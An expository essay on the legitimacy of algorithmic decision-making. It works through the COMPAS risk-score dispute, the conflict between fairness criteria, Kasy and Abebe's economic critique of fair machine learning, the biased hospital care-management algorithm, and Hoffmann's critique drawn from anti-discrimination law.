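# The legitimacy of algorithmic decision-making and the critique of fair machine learning

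## Fair machine learning and the question it leaves out

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whom to hire, detain, lend to or investigate. Some of this software only applies rules that officials wrote by hand. Most of the controversy concerns software built by machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Researchers in fair machine learning (fair-ML) define, measure and try to enforce fairness in those predictions. Fairness here usually means some form of equality between groups, such as black and white defendants.

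Critics of fair machine learning argue that before asking whether an algorithm treats two groups equally, one should ask whether the employer, court or agency may decide about people in this way at all. That is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether it is morally permissible for someone to hold and use decision-making power over others. Both questions arise in the case that made fair machine learning famous, a risk score used in a Florida county.

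### How a risk score works

In 2013 and 2014, most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire. Their answers went into COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program sold by the company Northpointe. The county used the scores mainly in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that Northpointe's core scores draw on 137 questions, some of which staff answer from criminal records. None of the questions asks about race, but some ask whether a parent ever went to prison, how often the defendant got into fights at school, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

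Facts of this kind are called the features of a prediction system. A model is a formula that turns features into a prediction of some measurable outcome, called the target. A developer typically takes a large set of past defendants whose later history is on record and finds the weighting of features that best matches their outcomes. The model then applies the same weighting to each new defendant. Northpointe keeps its calculation secret, but its guide for practitioners gives the target as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. ProPublica measured this by new arrests, which is what "reoffend" means below.

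COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, such as 5, and a consequence for reaching it, such as detention. In practice a judge sees the score and makes the final decision, but researchers usually simplify by assuming that the threshold determines the outcome.

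Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person the tool flags as risky who does not reoffend. A false negative is a person it rates as safe who does reoffend. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the choice depends on which mistake the court considers worse.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's story, published on 23 May 2016, opened with two arrests. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and tried to ride off on them with a friend. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse break-in.

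One pair of cases is little evidence about a tool that scores thousands of people, so ProPublica's reporters also followed 7,214 defendants for two years. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they treated every medium or high score as a flag. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk.

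In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that the right measure was what share of the people flagged by the tool reoffended. In ProPublica's own tables, this was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a flag meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a related case in a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They held that the proper test was calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, and they found that COMPAS passed it.

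ProPublica and Northpointe largely agreed on the counts but calculated different rates from them. Both calculations include the 805 black defendants whom the tool flagged but who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 whom the tool flagged. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's figure, since it gives the chance that the court will wrongly judge such a person dangerous. A judge deciding how much weight to give a flag needs Northpointe's figure.

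### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that in general even a better tool cannot satisfy both sides. To state the proof, let S be the score and t the threshold, so that the tool flags everyone with S > t. Let Y = 1 for a person who reoffends and Y = 0 for one who does not, and let G be the person's group, a or b. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among people for whom Z is true.

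Predictive parity is Northpointe's criterion. Among the people the tool flags, the same share must reoffend in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = b)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. The criterion also applies to hiring and lending, where it requires that the people selected from each group have the same average merit. In the formal literature, "merit" means whatever quality the decision-maker cares about.

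Error-rate balance is the criterion behind ProPublica's finding. The false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) must each be the same in both groups:

P(S > t | Y = 0, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = 0, G = b)

P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = a) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = b)

Equal selection rates, which many papers call statistical parity, require only that the tool flag the same share of each group, whatever those people go on to do:

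P(S > t | G = a) = P(S > t | G = b)

Chouldechova sets aside equal selection rates because she considers them hard to justify for predicting crime. They are better suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for proportionate numbers.

Simple arithmetic shows the conflict between predictive parity and error-rate balance. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. The tool works equally well for both groups in that 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, and it misses 40% of the reoffenders in each.

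| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity and half of error-rate balance, since the false negative rates match. Yet harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be flagged. This disparity arises because group A contains more reoffenders, not because anyone wrote a prejudice into the tool. The tool flags more members of group A, and 40% of the flags in each group are wrong, so group A receives more wrong flags, spread over fewer harmless people.

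Chouldechova's general formula links the four quantities, with p for the share of the group that reoffends:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the reoffending rate, p, is not, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a data-processing error that probably made both figures too high but barely changed the error rates. Given this gap in reoffending, a tool that met Northpointe's standard was bound to fail ProPublica's.

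A disparity that follows from arithmetic can still do harm. Chouldechova calculated the harm under a simple sentencing rule that gives a long sentence to everyone the tool flags and a short one to everyone else. Among people who never reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. At the rates ProPublica reported, if a flag added one year, black defendants who never reoffend would receive sentences about eleven weeks longer, on average, than white defendants who never reoffend.

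The arithmetic also doesn't determine which criterion to give up. One could keep predictive parity and equalise the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates diverge. In the example above, however, lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% would mean missing about 74% of its reoffenders, up from 40%. Chouldechova puts the corresponding figure for black defendants in the real COMPAS data at around 70%. At least in some cases, she prefers to give up exact predictive parity, which a court could do by setting a different threshold for each group. Two defendants with the same score might then be treated differently because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

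### The field that grew from the dispute

Statistical work on fairness is much older than COMPAS. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the field's definitions and assumptions, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. By the early 1970s some of them had noticed that their criteria conflicted. But ProPublica released its data along with its story, which gave computer scientists a public dataset on a matter of liberty and race, and a contradiction they could prove. Chouldechova proved it, and at about the same time Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibration conflicts with giving reoffenders in each group the same average score, and likewise non-reoffenders. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached a result very close to Chouldechova's.

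Definitions of fairness multiplied after that, and in 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a tutorial titled "21 fairness definitions and their politics". Other researchers developed ways to enforce a chosen definition by altering the data before training, building a constraint into the training itself, or adjusting thresholds afterwards. Outside universities, the same ideas became the bias audit, which tests whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups. The COMPAS story remains a standard introduction to the subject. For example, a University of Toronto lecture, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, begins with it and with the definitions that cannot all hold at once.

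Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that most work on fair machine learning takes as given the model's purpose, the people exposed to it, and the actions open to the decision-maker. Studies of pretrial detention often consider only two actions, release and detention, though a real court could also send text-message reminders of hearing dates or pay for transport and childcare so that defendants can attend. A fairness criterion can be used to check whether a court distributes detention evenly, but not whether detention is acceptable in the first place.

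### If there had been no disparity

To bring out the missing question, Narayanan (2025) asks in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica's analysis had found no racial disparity.

A person could easily answer no. Jailing people before trial because of what they might do is a form of what legal scholars call precrime, in which the state confines someone to prevent a future offence rather than to punish a past one. One long-standing objection is that this fails to respect people as responsible agents, who can still choose not to offend. Narayanan does not try to settle this debate, but he points out that it exists, that it does not depend on race, and that comparing error rates contributes nothing to it.

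ProPublica's own story included a case open to this kind of objection. In 2013, Paul Zilly appeared before a Wisconsin judge for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. The judge looked at the COMPAS scores, which rated Zilly at high risk of future violent crime, and said they were "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. One might object that Zilly received extra prison time for violence that had not happened, or that the formula was secret and so nearly impossible to challenge. Neither objection depends on how COMPAS treats anyone else. Most of the research that followed the story nevertheless focused on the racial disparity, which Narayanan attributes partly to how easily it can be turned into a clean mathematical problem.

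The definitions don't capture Zilly's complaint because each requires only that some quantity be equal across groups, and a wrong done equally to everyone meets that requirement. If a court jailed every defendant until trial, its selection rate and false positive rate would be 100% in every group, and its false negative rate would be zero. The court would satisfy both equal selection rates and error-rate balance.

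Whether a body is entitled to decide the way it does is a separate question from whether it treats groups equally. A public university may be fully entitled to select its students and still discriminate in doing so. A police force might have no right to use a face-recognition system even if it works equally well on every group. The questions are related, though, since persistent discrimination can be a reason to deny a body its power to decide.

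Defenders of risk scores reply that judges already guess at the future when they decide whom to release. Chouldechova ends her paper by noting a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do, and she warns against abandoning them "on the basis of negative headlines". This is a serious argument for preferring a score to a hunch if the court is going to detain people for their predicted conduct in any case, but it does not settle whether the court should. Whether the state may jail people for what they might do is a question of legitimacy that arises for intuitive judges as much as for software, while software raises the further question of whether the state may do so on the strength of a statistical score.

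Several writers raised the question of legitimacy between 2018 and 2023, some of them from inside the field. In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called the effort to "solve" bias in artificial intelligence a seductive diversion. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham asked whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse the principles that permit it, rather than building their account around fairness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put a chapter called *When is automated decision making legitimate?* before any formulas in their textbook *Fairness and machine learning*, which appeared in print in 2023 after years online. They write there that when an institution is unjust at its root, arguing over how fairly it distributes outcomes is "at best a waste of time" and can even strengthen its claim to legitimacy. Stone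 and Mittelstadt drew on that argument in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), but complained that critics of automated decisions had mostly invoked legitimacy without explaining, in the terms of political philosophy, what would confer it.

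## How the standard formulas adopt the decision-maker's goal

Most research on fair machine learning takes a system's purpose as given, but goals often conflict, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. A bank may want to maximise profit. A court may want both to detain fewer people and to protect the public, and data cannot determine how to weigh these aims. Someone who rejects the goal altogether has no reason to accept a system that achieves it, whichever fairness criteria the system meets.

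Designers usually narrow their chosen goal to something they can measure. A university that wants to educate people well may end up predicting its students' grades. A court predicts arrests and missed hearings, although a judge might also consider whether the defendant looks after someone at home. Earlier decisions also affect the data. Police decide whom to arrest, and therefore who gets a risk score. A court can observe reoffending only among people it released, so designers typically leave detained people out of the training data. The usual performance measures add up separate decisions as if every mistake of one kind were equally bad, so refusing someone a loan for a degree counts the same as refusing someone a loan for a holiday home.

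In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the economist Kasy and the computer scientist Abebe (2020) argue that the leading definitions of fairness use the decision-maker's goal as the standard of fair treatment, which goes further than leaving it unexamined. They base their argument on a small model.

### The decision-maker's problem

Suppose an employer is choosing whom to hire. Let W = 1 for a candidate it hires and W = 0 for one it rejects. M is the candidate's merit, here the value of what the person would produce, and c is the cost of hiring, here the wage. The employer wants to maximise

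μ = E[W(M − c)]

where E means the average over all candidates. Each person hired adds M − c to profits, and each person rejected adds nothing. With other meanings for M and c, the same formula describes a university admitting students or a court granting bail.

The employer cannot observe M in advance. It sees a candidate's features, X, and learns from past records the average merit of people with those features, m(X). Its best rule is to hire everyone whose predicted merit exceeds the cost:

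W = 1 if m(X) > c, and W = 0 otherwise

This is a threshold rule like the one researchers assume for COMPAS, except that the employer's costs determine the threshold. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) locates unfairness in the rule for using a prediction rather than in the prediction itself, because a prediction alone does not determine who is hired.

Mitchell and colleagues describe single-threshold fairness, which requires only that people with the same score receive the same decision, whatever their group. If the score is accurate and it is acceptable to evaluate decisions by simply adding up their individual values, a decision-maker meets this requirement just by pursuing its own goal.

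Other definitions can demand more. Kasy and Abebe work mainly with predictive parity, which they measure by the gap in average merit between the people hired from each group:

π = E[M | W = 1, G = a] − E[M | W = 1, G = b]

Predictive parity holds when π = 0. A common approach in fair machine learning is to maximise μ, the employer's profit, subject to that constraint. The employer may then have to give up some profit, but it still maximises profit, and the constraint compares people by M, their value to the employer. Neither formula includes what the candidates want from the decision, such as an income.

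### Fair by definition

Now suppose that the employer can predict perfectly, so that m(X) = M for every candidate. Suppose also that merit has only two values, 1 for a productive worker and 0 for an unproductive one, and that c lies between them. The employer's rule then selects exactly the people with M = 1. The average merit of the people hired is 1 in group a and 1 in group b, so

π = 1 − 1 = 0

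Kasy and Abebe state in their Observation 1 that an employer that predicts perfectly and pursues profit without any constraint is fair by definition, however unequal the groups are. If 80% of group a and 10% of group b count as productive, the employer hires at those rates and passes the test. It also satisfies error-rate balance, since it makes no errors.

In this setting, an employer can violate predictive parity only by turning down profitable workers because it dislikes their group (which economists call taste-based discrimination), measuring merit wrongly, or predicting merit imperfectly. All three are obstacles to profit as well as to fairness, so Kasy and Abebe see little critical potential in the definition.

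The assumption that merit has only two values matters more than they acknowledge. When merit comes in degrees, a perfectly informed employer can hire everyone worth more than the wage and still fail predictive parity, because the people hired from one group may be worth more on average than those hired from another. Error-rate balance, extended to degrees of merit, requires that people of equal merit have the same chance of being hired in each group, and an employer that hires on merit alone always meets that requirement. The observation therefore holds more generally for error-rate balance, the criterion behind ProPublica's finding, than for predictive parity, which Northpointe defended.

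### Three limits

Kasy and Abebe use the model to make three criticisms. For each, they give an example of a change that makes decisions fairer by the formula but makes outcomes more unequal.

One criticism is that the formulas accept any inequality that merit explains, whatever caused the differences in merit. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. The company passes over two black employees, Lakisha and Jamal. An audit finds that the algorithm predicted Lakisha was more likely to have children and Jamal to be caring for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the algorithm does not discriminate, because it maximises profits as intended.

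The corresponding example in the model concerns better prediction. Suppose that 80% of group a and 60% of group b are productive, that the groups are the same size, and that c is 0.5. An employer that knows only each candidate's group expects to profit from hiring anyone, so it hires everyone. Its hires have an average merit of 0.8 in group a and 0.6 in group b, which violates predictive parity. If the employer acquires a perfect test, it hires only productive people and the violation disappears, but 20% of group a and 40% of group b no longer have jobs. The formula assumes that an employer is entitled to turn away unproductive workers. That view may well be reasonable, but it needs its own defence.

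Kasy and Abebe also object that fairness criteria cover only treatment within the algorithm and leave out the inequalities that already exist between people. Their example is the abolition of an affirmative-action subsidy. There are 100 candidates, 25 in each combination of group and merit. Members of group a start with an outcome of 1, which could stand for family wealth, and members of group b start with 0. A job adds 1 to anyone's outcome. The employer can see merit perfectly, and at first the government pays the employer 1 for each hire from group b. An unproductive worker from that group then brings in 0 + 1 − c, which is more than zero, so the employer hires all of group b.

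| 25 candidates each | Hired with subsidy | Outcome | Hired without subsidy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, productive | Yes | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Group a, unproductive | No | 1 | No | 1 |
| Group b, productive | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Group b, unproductive | Yes | 1 | No | 0 |

With the subsidy, the average merit of the people hired is 1 in group a and 0.5 in group b, so the employer fails predictive parity. Without it, both averages are 1 and the employer passes.

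The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shows what happens to inequality. With the subsidy, the mean outcome is 1.25. A quarter of the candidates are 0.75 above it and the rest are 0.25 below it:

(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 3/16

Without the subsidy, the mean is 1. A quarter of the candidates are 1 above it, a quarter are 1 below it, and the other half are exactly at the mean:

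(1² + 1² + 0² + 0²)/4 = 1/2

The gap between the two groups' average outcomes also doubles, from 0.5 to 1. The example leaves out the cost to the taxpayers who fund the subsidy, so it cannot show that the subsidy is good policy, but it does show that predictive parity is a poor way to judge it. Under that criterion, abolishing the subsidy would count as an improvement regardless of where group b started.

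The remaining criticism concerns inequality within groups. Suppose that c is 0.7, that half of group a has a merit of 1 and half has 2, and that group b is split equally among merits of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The employer can see each candidate's merit and hires everyone with a merit of at least 1. The average merit of its hires is 1.5 in group a and 2 in group b, which violates predictive parity. A law then requires parity, and the employer complies by rejecting everyone in group a with a merit of 1, which raises the average for that group's hires to 2. Nobody in group b gains. If a person's outcome is their merit plus 1 for having a job, the gap between the two halves of group a doubles from 1 to 2, and the variance across all candidates rises from about 1.2 to 1.6.

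The employer could have complied without making any candidate worse off. If it also hired the people in group b with a merit of 0, that group's average would fall to 1.5 and match group a's. With 400 candidates in each group, this would cost the employer 70 units of profit (100 hires at a loss of 0.7 each), while the rejections cost it 60 (200 fewer hires, each worth 0.3 in profit). Both options satisfy the fairness constraint, so the employer chooses the one that better serves its own goal, profit.

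### COMPAS again, measured in days of jail

Kasy and Abebe applied their argument to the Broward County data that ProPublica released. They treated a COMPAS score above 4 as the decision, reoffending within two years as merit in their technical sense, and time in jail as the outcome that defendants care about. They compared the real scores with two hypothetical sets. In the "affirmative action" scenario, they lowered every black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the "perfect predictability" scenario, they gave a score of 10 to everyone who reoffended and 1 to everyone else.

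Calculating jail time under hypothetical scores requires an estimate of how much a high score adds to a person's time in jail. The estimate came from a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly sorted people into small groups with similar features and compared those who did and did not receive a high score within each group. The features were race, sex, age, charge degree and criminal record, including juvenile offences.

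| | Affirmative action | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants flagged | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| Flagged black defendants who reoffend | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Flagged white defendants who reoffend | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean jail time, black defendants (days) | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Mean jail time, white defendants (days) | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
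| Racial gap in mean jail time (days) | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range, all defendants (days) | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

The scores become fairer from left to right by the standard of predictive parity, as the gap in reoffending among flagged people shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to 0. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality grows at each step, both between and within races, but their figures only partly support this. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the affirmative-action scenario and the actual scores, but it does not widen further under perfect prediction. The interquartile range, the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles, barely changes at the first step and more than doubles at the second. It also covers all defendants together, so it does not measure inequality within each race.

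The estimates are fragile. They depend on the assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded features, a high score is unrelated to anything else that affects time in jail. But the score depends partly on a defendant's answers to the questionnaire, which may reflect circumstances that a judge would weigh anyway. Abebe and Kasy (2021) call the assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration" in slides with the same title as the paper. The average jail time for all defendants also rises from 44 to 57 days under perfect prediction, although the share of people flagged hardly changes. Abebe and Kasy do not explain the increase.

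Even if the figures were exact, a more unequal distribution would not necessarily be worse. Almost four in ten of the people flagged by the actual scores do not reoffend, whereas perfect prediction would flag nobody wrongly. Someone who thinks jail time should track reoffending would welcome the more unequal distribution, while someone who objects to jailing people for predicted offences would not. The recalculation shows that predictive parity and equality of outcomes can diverge, but choosing between them requires a moral argument.

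Kasy and Abebe nevertheless recommend that auditors measure outcomes in roughly this way. The auditor first decides which outcome matters, whose outcomes to count and how to measure inequality. The auditor then estimates, preferably from an experiment, how the decision changes that measure for people with each set of features, and adds up the changes that a new algorithm would cause. Narayanan gives a reason for the extra work, writing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a nebulous relationship with real outcomes for people.

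### Power as implied welfare weights

Auditing outcomes does not show who chose the goal. Kasy and Abebe connect this choice to the ownership of data and algorithms, since whoever controls them usually decides what to maximise. To measure power, they borrow from the economics of taxation, where a welfare weight is the value that a policy assigns to giving a particular person one more unit of benefit. Economists normally choose the weights first, often giving higher ones to the poor, and then calculate the best policy. Kasy and Abebe start from the decisions and work out which weights would make them the best available.

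Let ω(x) be the weight on people with features x, and let g(x) be the amount such people gain on average from a favourable decision. If each favourable decision costs c, a body that maximised weighted benefits would decide in a person's favour when

ω(x) × g(x) > c

Suppose each place in a hospital programme costs 100. If the hospital admits a patient who would gain 50, the implied weight on that patient is above 100/50 = 2. If it turns away a patient who would gain 400, the implied weight is below 100/400 = 0.25. The hospital is acting as though a unit of benefit to the first patient were worth more than eight times a unit to the second, even if it doesn't hold that view or has never thought about welfare.

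Kasy and Abebe present these weights as one measure of people's "effective social power". The measure can reveal whose interests a system serves even when its designers describe it as neutral. It is weaker as an account of power, because the weights depend on who gains from the choice of goal rather than who makes it. Suppose a ministry secretly designs an algorithm that favours the poorest applicants for a benefit. The implied weights on those applicants would be high, even though they had no say in the design and the ministry could reverse it at any time.

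### A bad target or a bad goal

Sometimes the decision-maker's goal is acceptable but the target that stands in for it is flawed. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing and primary-care appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

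At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. The gap arose because it predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers such as poor access to care and lower trust in doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in health at each score would raise the black share of the patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

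The algorithm passed a calibration test on its own target, future cost: patients with the same score had about the same costs whether they were black or white. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. If "merit" is future cost, the system was close to fair. An auditor could find the problem only by asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and found that predicting a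 combined index of health and cost reduced the gap in illness between black and white patients with the same scores by 84%.

A distorted target can also make additional data harmful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since fewer offences lead to the same record there. A model that predicts arrests will still rate the person as riskier, because the police are more likely to arrest them again. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. An agency could therefore approach the perfect prediction of its target in Observation 1 while getting worse at predicting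 what it cares about.

Choosing a better target answers the complaint that a system measures its goal badly. Few people object to giving extra care to the sickest patients, so a measure closer to sickness serves a goal that most people already accept. But someone who believes that courts should not jail people for future crimes would still have reason to object if a court replaced arrests with a flawless measure of offending.

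The hospital case doesn't fit this contrast so neatly. Obermeyer and colleagues note that one purpose of such programmes is to reduce spending, which made cost a reasonable target from the manufacturer's point of view. If an insurer wanted only to save money, cost would express its goal accurately, and the disparity would result from the goal itself. Whether there is a technical error to correct therefore depends on which purpose the institution ought to have. Once someone has decided what the programme is for, software can help with the technical part. For example, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity, which compares possible targets for bias using a sample of only 1,024 patients.

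### How far the critique reaches

The claim that fairness formulas adopt the decision-maker's goal is true of the leading merit-based definitions, but not of all definitions. Equal selection rates, for example, take no account of what the candidates would produce. Kasy and Abebe concede in a footnote that definitions of this kind fall outside their description, and Kasy later treats equal selection as a halfway point between merit-based fairness and equality of welfare. It falls short of equal welfare because an equal share of jobs does not make people equally well off if one group started with less. Equal selection also ignores differences within groups.

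The merit-based definitions also reflect different viewpoints. As in the COMPAS dispute, Mitchell and colleagues associate predictive parity with the decision-maker and error-rate balance with the people being judged. Kasy and Abebe could correctly answer that the court still chose reoffending as the basis for comparison, but a criterion that uses the court's categories can still protect defendants against the court's mistakes.

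A more serious difficulty is that prediction is never perfect, while Observation 1 assumes that it is. Kasy responds with a theorem about decision-makers that come close. For two-valued merit and a cost c between 0 and 1, he defines regret, R, as the profit an employer loses compared with perfect knowledge:

R = c × P(M = 0, W = 1) + (1 − c) × P(M = 1, W = 0)

He then proves that among people with the same merit, m, the gap between the two groups' selection rates can be no larger than

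R/min(c, 1 − c) × [1/P(G = a, M = m) + 1/P(G = b, M = m)]

The same kind of limit applies to the gap in merit among people who receive the same decision. As regret approaches zero, so do the gaps, and predictive parity no longer conflicts with error-rate balance. Kasy concludes that a firm that predicts well and maximises profit will nearly satisfy most standard definitions of fairness.

How close depends on the error rate. When c is one half, the term before the brackets equals the share of people the employer misjudges. If the four combinations of group and merit are equally common, the term in brackets is 8, so an employer that misjudges 2% of candidates can have a gap of at most 16 percentage points. COMPAS misclassified about 35% of the black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. At that rate the limit is 280 percentage points, which is too high to exclude any possible gap. For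 tools this inaccurate, the theorem gives no reason to expect that pursuing the decision-maker's goal will produce fairness, and a fairness constraint can require a court to detain different people.

One of Kasy's own examples also shows that a profit-maximising employer can fail predictive parity. Suppose that half of each group is productive and half passes a test. In group a, everyone who passes is productive and nobody who fails is. In group b, 75% of those who pass are productive and 25% of those who fail are. An employer with a cost of 0.5 makes as much profit as its information allows by hiring everyone who passes. Its hires then have an average merit of 1 in group a and 0.75 in group b, which violates predictive parity. Kasy's general statement that the literature defines bias as a deviation from profit maximisation is therefore too strong. The criteria coincide with the employer's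 goal when its information is nearly perfect, but can conflict with it otherwise.

A defender of the formulas could also accept most of the critique but deny that it is an objection. On this reading, predictive parity is a conditional test that does not endorse the employer's goal: if it is legitimate to select people for their productivity, then an employer should apply that standard evenly. The test is useful when people agree that the goal is acceptable, as they often do in hiring. It becomes misleading when an auditor reports that a system is fair without adding that this assumes the goal is legitimate.

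Some recent work tries to include the interests of decision subjects in the calculation. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can even leave every group worse off. Kasy proposes judging an algorithm by its effect on everyone's welfare, using a formula that gives more weight to gains for people who have less. He allows that the formula could also include the decision-maker's profits, with their own weight. Either version would count the loss to group b when the subsidy ends. But somebody has to choose the weights, and an agency could distribute the benefits of a decision well without having the right to make it.

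*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) measures the decision-maker's interests separately from those of the decision subjects. It poses six questions, covering what the decision-maker gains, what the decision subjects gain, which groups to compare, what gives people a claim to equal consideration, what pattern of distribution is just, and how much of the decision-maker's benefit to give up for it. The answers produce one score for the decision-maker's benefit and another for fairness. They also produce a chart of the decision rules for which neither score can improve without lowering the other. This makes the trade-off visible and gives decision subjects a part in defining fairness. The framework also assumes that the decision-maker "pursues reasonable goals", and none of the six questions covers whether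 those goals are reasonable.

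## Hoffmann on the limits borrowed from anti-discrimination law

A year before Kasy and Abebe used economics to criticise fairness research, Hoffmann (2019) made a related criticism in *Where fairness fails*, drawing on American civil-rights law. Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington, argues that people who try to make algorithms fair have copied three habits that scholars had long criticised in anti-discrimination law: looking for a culprit, considering one kind of disadvantage at a time, and counting only the goods that somebody can hand out. She thinks their work therefore leaves in place the hierarchy that puts some groups above others. Her argument covers only the United States, and she presents these habits as limits that researchers might overcome.

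### Looking for a culprit

Hoffmann takes her account of the culprit from the legal scholar Alan Freeman, whose *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978) distinguished two ways of understanding racial discrimination. From the victim's perspective, it is a condition that includes a lack of jobs, money and housing, and it lasts until the condition changes. From the perpetrator's perspective, it is something particular people do, and a court has dealt with it once those people stop.

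Freeman argued that the Supreme Court had nearly always taken the perpetrator's perspective, which required victims to prove that somebody intended to discriminate (fault) and that this person's conduct produced the harm (causation). Detroit, for example, had illegally segregated its schools, and a lower court found that the city's schools would soon be entirely black unless the remedy included the surrounding suburbs. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to include the suburbs because nobody had proved that discrimination by the state or a school district had caused the segregation between them and the city.

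Hoffmann finds that work on algorithms shares anti-discrimination law's habit of looking for a single culprit. Some people blame the "blind spots" of programmers and recommend more diverse teams. Others accept that nobody meant any harm and say that old prejudices "sneak in" through the training data. In her view, this second account merely replaces bad actors with bad data or bad algorithms, so the blame still falls on one faulty part. It also lets companies treat prejudice as contamination from outside. She mocks the unconscious-bias seminars after which "we" can "count our demons exorcized".

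Looking for a faulty part in an algorithm can mean missing the conditions around it. In the hospital case, for example, a better prediction target would direct more help to black patients, but it would not remove the barriers to care that had probably lowered spending on them.

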